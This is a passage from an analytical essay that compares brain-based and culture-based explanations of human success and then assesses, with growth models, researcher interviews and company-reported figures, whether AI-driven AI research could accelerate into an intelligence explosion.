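Brain size is a crude measure, since a cow's brain weighs about as much as a chimpanzee's. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead, by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Her figures for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are 16 billion neurons in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. The prefrontal region, which we use for planning and abstract thought, contains the same proportion of neurons in humans as in other primates. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary,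 human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012), Herculano-Houzel describes the human brain as an enlarged version of a common primate design. The human data are limited, because her average of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain comes from only four men, according to Live Science's *Human Brain Loses Billions of Neurons in New Analysis*.

Humans have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Defenders can take this as evidence that a small increase in neurons can make a large difference, while critics can conclude that the human advantage comes mostly from something other than neurons.

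### Knowledge that accumulates

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy a technique, improve it and pass on the improved version, so after many generations they have tools that none of them could have invented alone. He attributes this to social abilities, such as forming shared goals, paying attention to the same thing and teaching. Chimpanzees also learn some habits from one another. Nobody disputes that humans build on such habits over generations far more than any other species, but Stout and Hecht (2017) note that researchers disagree about whether any other animal does so at all.

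In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes capable explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, on their way back from crossing the continent. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later found nardoo themselves and learned to grind it into flour, but they did not know the other steps in preparing it. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the local methods, which included mixing the flour with plenty of water, made it much safer. Burke and Wills ate a lot of nardoo but still wasted away and died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party found him.

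The Yandruwandha only had to copy their elders carefully. They did not need to know anything about vitamins or be cleverer than Burke and Wills. The case shows how little intelligence can achieve without the right knowledge. It does less to explain why humans outdid chimpanzees, because the explorers and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain, and a chimpanzee that watched the Yandruwandha cook would not have learned the recipe.

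### Toddlers against apes

Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues tested the cultural explanation in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by comparing young children with apes. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

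The researchers reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should lead by similar margins on both kinds of task.

| Percentage of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
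| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Seeing what someone is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but about twice as well on the social ones. Orangutans have more neurons in the cortex than chimpanzees but did worse on the physical tasks, so performance must depend on more than the number of neurons.

The children's age helps explain the equal physical scores. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes an explanation from the journal *Science* that the researchers chose an age at which children's physical skills are about the same as chimpanzees'. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Ten-year-old children would have done much better than toddlers, but they would have had years of schooling, so testing them would not have separated the effects of brains and culture.

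The size of the social gap also depends heavily on one task. The overall social score averages three parts, one of which consists only of copying a demonstrated solution, which each participant tried three times. Without that part, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Still, copying is the most important ability according to the cultural explanation, and the children led on four of the other five social tasks.

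Herrmann and colleagues also mention that humans may be especially good at reasoning about hidden causes, such as other people's intentions, since the children also did better on three of the four tasks that involved cause and effect. That would be a more general ability than social skill. The researchers add that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have not built up a culture, which suggests that being good with people is not enough to produce one.

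### A chimpanzee's memory

A well-known experiment from the same year seemed to show that chimpanzees can beat us at a purely mental task. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa showed five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, on a touch screen and then covered them with white squares. The subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, nine university students did about as well as a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still got about 79 per cent of trials right, while the students' average fell to about 38 per cent.

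However, Ayumu had practised the task many times and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. Cook (2010) also found no reason to believe that chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory, but thought it interesting that the chimpanzees did well without being able to rehearse the numbers in words.

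Critics of the single scale therefore can't cite Ayumu as an ape that outdoes humans. But his performance also makes it harder to attribute human success to a generally better memory. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a later test in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

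### Brains that can carry a culture

A species needs suitable brains to have much culture, so culture does not rule out an explanation based on brains. Stout and Hecht describe a family of theories in which humans accumulate more complex cultures mainly because individuals became more intelligent. Yudkowsky imagines someone arguing that even if we could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

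A small improvement in memory or imitation could have greatly increased the number of techniques our ancestors knew, even if they became no more inventive. Suppose each generation invents one new technique, and each existing technique has a probability p of surviving into the next generation. The number of techniques in use then settles at 1/(1 − p), which is 10 if p is 0.9, 20 if p is 0.95 and 100 if p is 0.99.

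Yudkowsky and Henrich could therefore both be right about the facts. A modest change in brains may have had enormous effects, but only because culture multiplied them. If so, it makes little sense to ask how much of the moon landing we owe to brains and how much to culture.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* considers why other animals never acquired skills such as language and teaching. Such skills may be of little use to a species without good memory and social abilities, or too complex for it to acquire. Natural selection may also have failed to favour them even though they would have been useful. A speaker needs a listener, for example, so the first animal to develop a language would have gained nothing from it. The essay gives this last explanation a 45 per cent chance of being the most important, making it the most likely of the three by a small margin, but calls the figures very rough.

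### What evolution was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the sudden rise of humans may be weak evidence about AI if natural selection missed a useful change for millions of years. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicts that AI will transform the economy without a sudden jump, though still very fast by historical standards.

Christiano points out that chimpanzees did not evolve under pressure to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. A few simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but natural selection favours only what helps an animal leave descendants now. Even in humans, brilliance does not reliably lead to more children. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme intelligence, had only one. Once culture began to help our ancestors reproduce, natural selection favoured those who were better at it, and their abilities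 improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems more useful all the time. Christiano therefore expects them to find the simple improvements early and to make steadier progress.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution. One is that an animal's genes cannot record what it learns, so most of its learning is lost when it dies. Culture let our ancestors pass on more of what they learned. AI developers never faced this problem, because they can save a trained system and continue from there.

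Developers can overlook simple improvements too. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which most AI researchers dismissed for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in a 1969 book. Developers also often train a system on something easy to measure, such as predicting text, and hope other abilities will follow. An important ability could then appear suddenly because nobody was aiming at it, much as culture did in our ancestors. The essay puts the chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement at only 30 per cent.

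Christiano's argument is a good reason not to predict the speed of AI progress from the speed of human evolution, but it does not show that progress will be slow. Engineers who aim directly at an ability may reach it much sooner than evolution, which reached it by accident.

### Machines that can copy one another

If humans outdid other apes because they had better brains, a better design could put a single machine far ahead of us without vastly more computing power. Its makers might get little warning, since the design might have seemed only slightly better than its predecessor.

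If culture explains why humans outdid other apes, machines already have part of that advantage, because language models begin with a large share of written human knowledge. They can't make the same gain again, so further progress would depend on how well machines discover new things and share them.

Machines would be much better than humans at sharing knowledge. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won, but the team played far better than its best members could have alone. Yudkowsky observes that if the players had been AIs, they could have copied the skills of their strongest member. He suspects that humans have only just begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, and may be "1% over the threshold".

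He also raises an objection to his own view. Going from no sharing to a little may have brought most of the benefit, so going from a little to perfect sharing might add much less. But he asks why such large gains followed the printing press, which only made sharing more efficient, if speech and writing had already brought the main benefit.

In the example of techniques passed down the generations, perfect copying means p is 1. Nothing is lost, so the number of techniques never levels off, but it still grows by only one per generation. Machines might get through a "generation" in a day, so the growth would be very fast by human standards. It would accelerate only if the machines also used what they had learned to make discoveries more quickly.

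The cultural explanation also suggests that a company could get ahead by running a million copies of one model and letting them share every discovery with one another but with nobody else, since the copies would form something like a private civilisation.

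## Does AI research by AI speed itself up?

A million copies of a model that share their discoveries would probably do AI research faster than people do now. But an intelligence explosion also requires each round of discoveries to bring the next round sooner, even though the easiest ideas have already been found. Economists have a short equation for this, and since 2025 researchers have tried to estimate its parameters.

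### The standard model

Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research of a given standard one unit of computing power can do. If programmers halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, A doubles, and the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. λ measures the gain from more researchers working at once. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the trend that Bloom and colleagues documented and Thorstad relies on.

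When AI does all the research, L equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. If C stays fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

and k is a constant that combines δ and C. The percentage growth of A is kA^(r−1), which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and λ is 0.5.

| β | r | A at time t | A at time 1/k | A at time 4/k |
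|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1/(1 − 0.2kt)^5 | 3.05 | 3,125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | e^(kt) | 2.72 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | (1 + 0.2kt)^5 | 2.49 | 19 |

Each time A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, which on its own would make progress 41 per cent faster. If β is 0.3, harder ideas take away 19 per cent of that speed, so percentage growth still rises by 15 per cent. A then becomes infinite at time 5/k, which is ten years if k is 0.5 a year. If β is 0.7, harder ideas take away 38 per cent, and percentage growth falls by 13 per cent with every doubling, though A still rises without limit.

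At time 1/k, the explosive curve is only 22 per cent above the fading one, but by 4/k it is more than 160 times as high. Finding out early which curve we are following therefore requires very good data.

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson instead use r for the ratio λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. The dividing line is 1 under both definitions, but other values differ. If λ is 0.5, an r of 1.2 in Eth and Davidson's sense corresponds to an r of only 1.08 in the equation above, and A becomes infinite at time 12/k instead of 5/k.

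Eth and Davidson argued that AI researchers could plausibly overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a companion report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden considered values of the ratio from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Outcomes across that range run from progress that quickly fades to a rapid explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that historical estimates agree that a constant number of human researchers could not make software progress accelerate. An explosion would therefore require a growing supply of AI labour.

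### Growth that never reaches infinity

Ord thinks the standard equation makes infinity too easy to reach, because under it any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose instead that dA/dt = A ln A, as could happen if researchers learn a little from one another and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10²⁰ after three. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but stays finite at every date.

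Improvement is also continuous in the equation, whereas an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it is always one year, and each generation adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², becomes infinite after one year. With separate generations, A is always finite, because only a finite number of generations have finished by any date and each adds a finite amount.

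A has a vertical asymptote, a date at which it becomes infinite, only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of computers that keep doubling in speed, A becomes infinite even if each generation adds only 1. If generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, as in the sum that Yampolskiy used against Walsh, so there is no asymptote, however much each generation adds.

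Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that keep shortening the training of their successors, but did not suggest that this could go on indefinitely. Ord expects the time between generations of AI to reach a minimum. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but gains from this alone would soon run out. He considers it plausible that growth will accelerate while generation times fall, continue at a fast exponential rate once they stop falling, and finally level off.

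Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up in progress would bring many of the dangers even if it accelerated no further.

A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so Ord regards these models as something of a lower bound. AI researchers could also work on intelligence when that would bring more progress. But even unlimited computing power might not produce a machine that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and Ord thinks performance may level off on tasks that it can't mark.

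### Whether experiments hold research back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thought can replace extra experiments, for example by helping researchers choose which ones to run.

Whitfill and Wu used a measure called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company minimising its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per researcher. A high σ means that labour and computing can easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu worked out what an explosion requires when computing power stays fixed. The table gives their conditions in terms of λ, β and the weight of computing in research, γ. Its last column assumes that γ is 0.5.

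| σ | Condition for an explosion | Result if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β | Explosion |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β | Growth fades |
| Below 1 | β is negative | Growth fades |

A negative β would mean each discovery makes the next easier to find. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, a software explosion on a fixed stock of computers is unlikely.

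They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On this measure σ is 2.58, well above the level at which an explosion is possible.

But the largest models also grew, so experiments at close to full scale needed more and more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

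The two versions of the model therefore give opposite answers from the same data, and Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which is right. The data are also weak. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and experiments took the other 90. A wrong ratio would not matter if it was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

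Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are a reliable guide, a company can run a thousand of them in place of one full-scale test. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions in the table, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests could make them easier to meet.

Another problem is that some discoveries work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability equals T, the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more computers.

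Better AI can help pay for those computers. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider what happens when AI also speeds up other technologies and the production of goods. This wider loop could relieve a shortage of computing power, but it would work more slowly than a loop that needs only software, because companies have to build chips and power supplies.

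### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

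Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen recent progress more closely, and some recalled earlier objections that proved false. But their employers also need to impress investors, and people who believe in the idea are more likely to join such companies. Academics have the opposite incentive, and one doctoral student said that colleagues who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

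Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations. The numbers therefore don't show how common each view is among AI researchers. The interviews also took place before the large increase in companies' use of AI in 2026.

Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most advanced research systems for internal use. If they are right, the public will depend more on what the companies choose to report.

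### What the companies report

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

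The companies produced every figure in this table about themselves.

| Measure | Reported figure | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1 per cent in February 2026, 26 per cent in August | Anthropic |
| Share in which Claude leads or collaborates | Over 90 per cent in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code added per engineer per day | About eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
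| Staff's estimate of their productivity gain from Claude | About fourfold in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

Anthropic based its index on internal documents and Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, the share of work that Claude leads does not measure speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably also saves time on the work it shares with people, but the index doesn't show how much.

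Anthropic judges its overall pace more cautiously than the table might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Its engineers were nevertheless adding eight times as much code.

These figures can all be true. Writing code is only part of research, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Researchers also duplicate work and wait for experiments. In the standard model with λ at 0.5, a fourfold increase in research labour would only double the pace of research.

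The fourfold figure may also be too high. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

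Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI presumably thinks this is worth the money, but the chart doesn't show how much more its researchers discovered.

Outside tests avoid some of these problems. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours and roughly $2,500, though it called this estimate very uncertain. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest. This test measures discoveries instead of code, but it involves one small model that people had already improved a great deal.

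### How close research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, used the available data to estimate whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. In their model it can if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The return to research is λ/β, the ratio that Eth and Davidson call r. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because the efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled every year and so have the companies' staff and computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a 4.5-point gain would have to at least double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

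They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. For the end, they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. This works out to a gain of 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

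Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But they think the gain per point is increasing, so an average over the whole period may understate the current gain.

The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency now rises tenfold a year when all stages of AI development are included. If staff and computing power still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research inputs have begun to grow faster, which would lower the return. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration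 as very loose and says that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

AI might also speed up only some kinds of research. If a company's programs run on its chips at half their possible speed, AI can at most double that speed. Progress would then surge and slow down unless AI could also improve the other parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in the near term is more likely to be confined to narrow abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the results. The index combines many abilities into one number, so it may not show whether the relevant ones are improving.

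Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether it is self-reinforcing. He compares how much an improvement raises research productivity with how much harder further improvement becomes. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More money and computing power can produce fast progress even when the ratio is below 1. When the ratio first rises above 1, the effect may be too small to notice.

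The length of a cycle limits how fast such gains can grow, much as in Ord's argument. If each cycle multiplies an initial advantage by 1.5 and takes six months, the advantage cannot double faster than about every ten months, however much research the company does in each cycle.

Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross the threshold before any company does. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.7 as much at the same company and 0.4 as much at its rival. Each company alone is below the threshold, but across both companies the further improvements are worth 1.1 times the original. This fits Hanson's picture of an AI industry that grows by sharing improvements.

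### What would settle it

Public tests cannot settle the question because they measure what a model can do, not how much it speeds up the work of building its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point and calls for evidence from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the supply of such evidence as patchy and voluntary.

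Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord wants companies to report how long each new generation of models takes to develop. Outside auditors would have to check the figures, since companies have reasons to exaggerate progress to investors and play it down to regulators.

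An experiment would provide better evidence than staff surveys. A company could give some randomly chosen research teams a model that scores five points higher on Epoch's index than the model the other teams use. If each point raises research output by 15 per cent, the teams with the better model should get about twice as much research done. The company would have to count useful discoveries, because lines of code and hours saved could rise much faster than progress.

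Companies could test the computing bottleneck in a similar way by randomly varying how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would achieve almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of experiments is not holding research back.

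Ord shows that even a perfect measurement over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out growth towards infinity, because the returns to research may change later. Companies would therefore need to repeat the experiments with each new generation of models to see whether the gain per point was still rising and the time between generations still falling.
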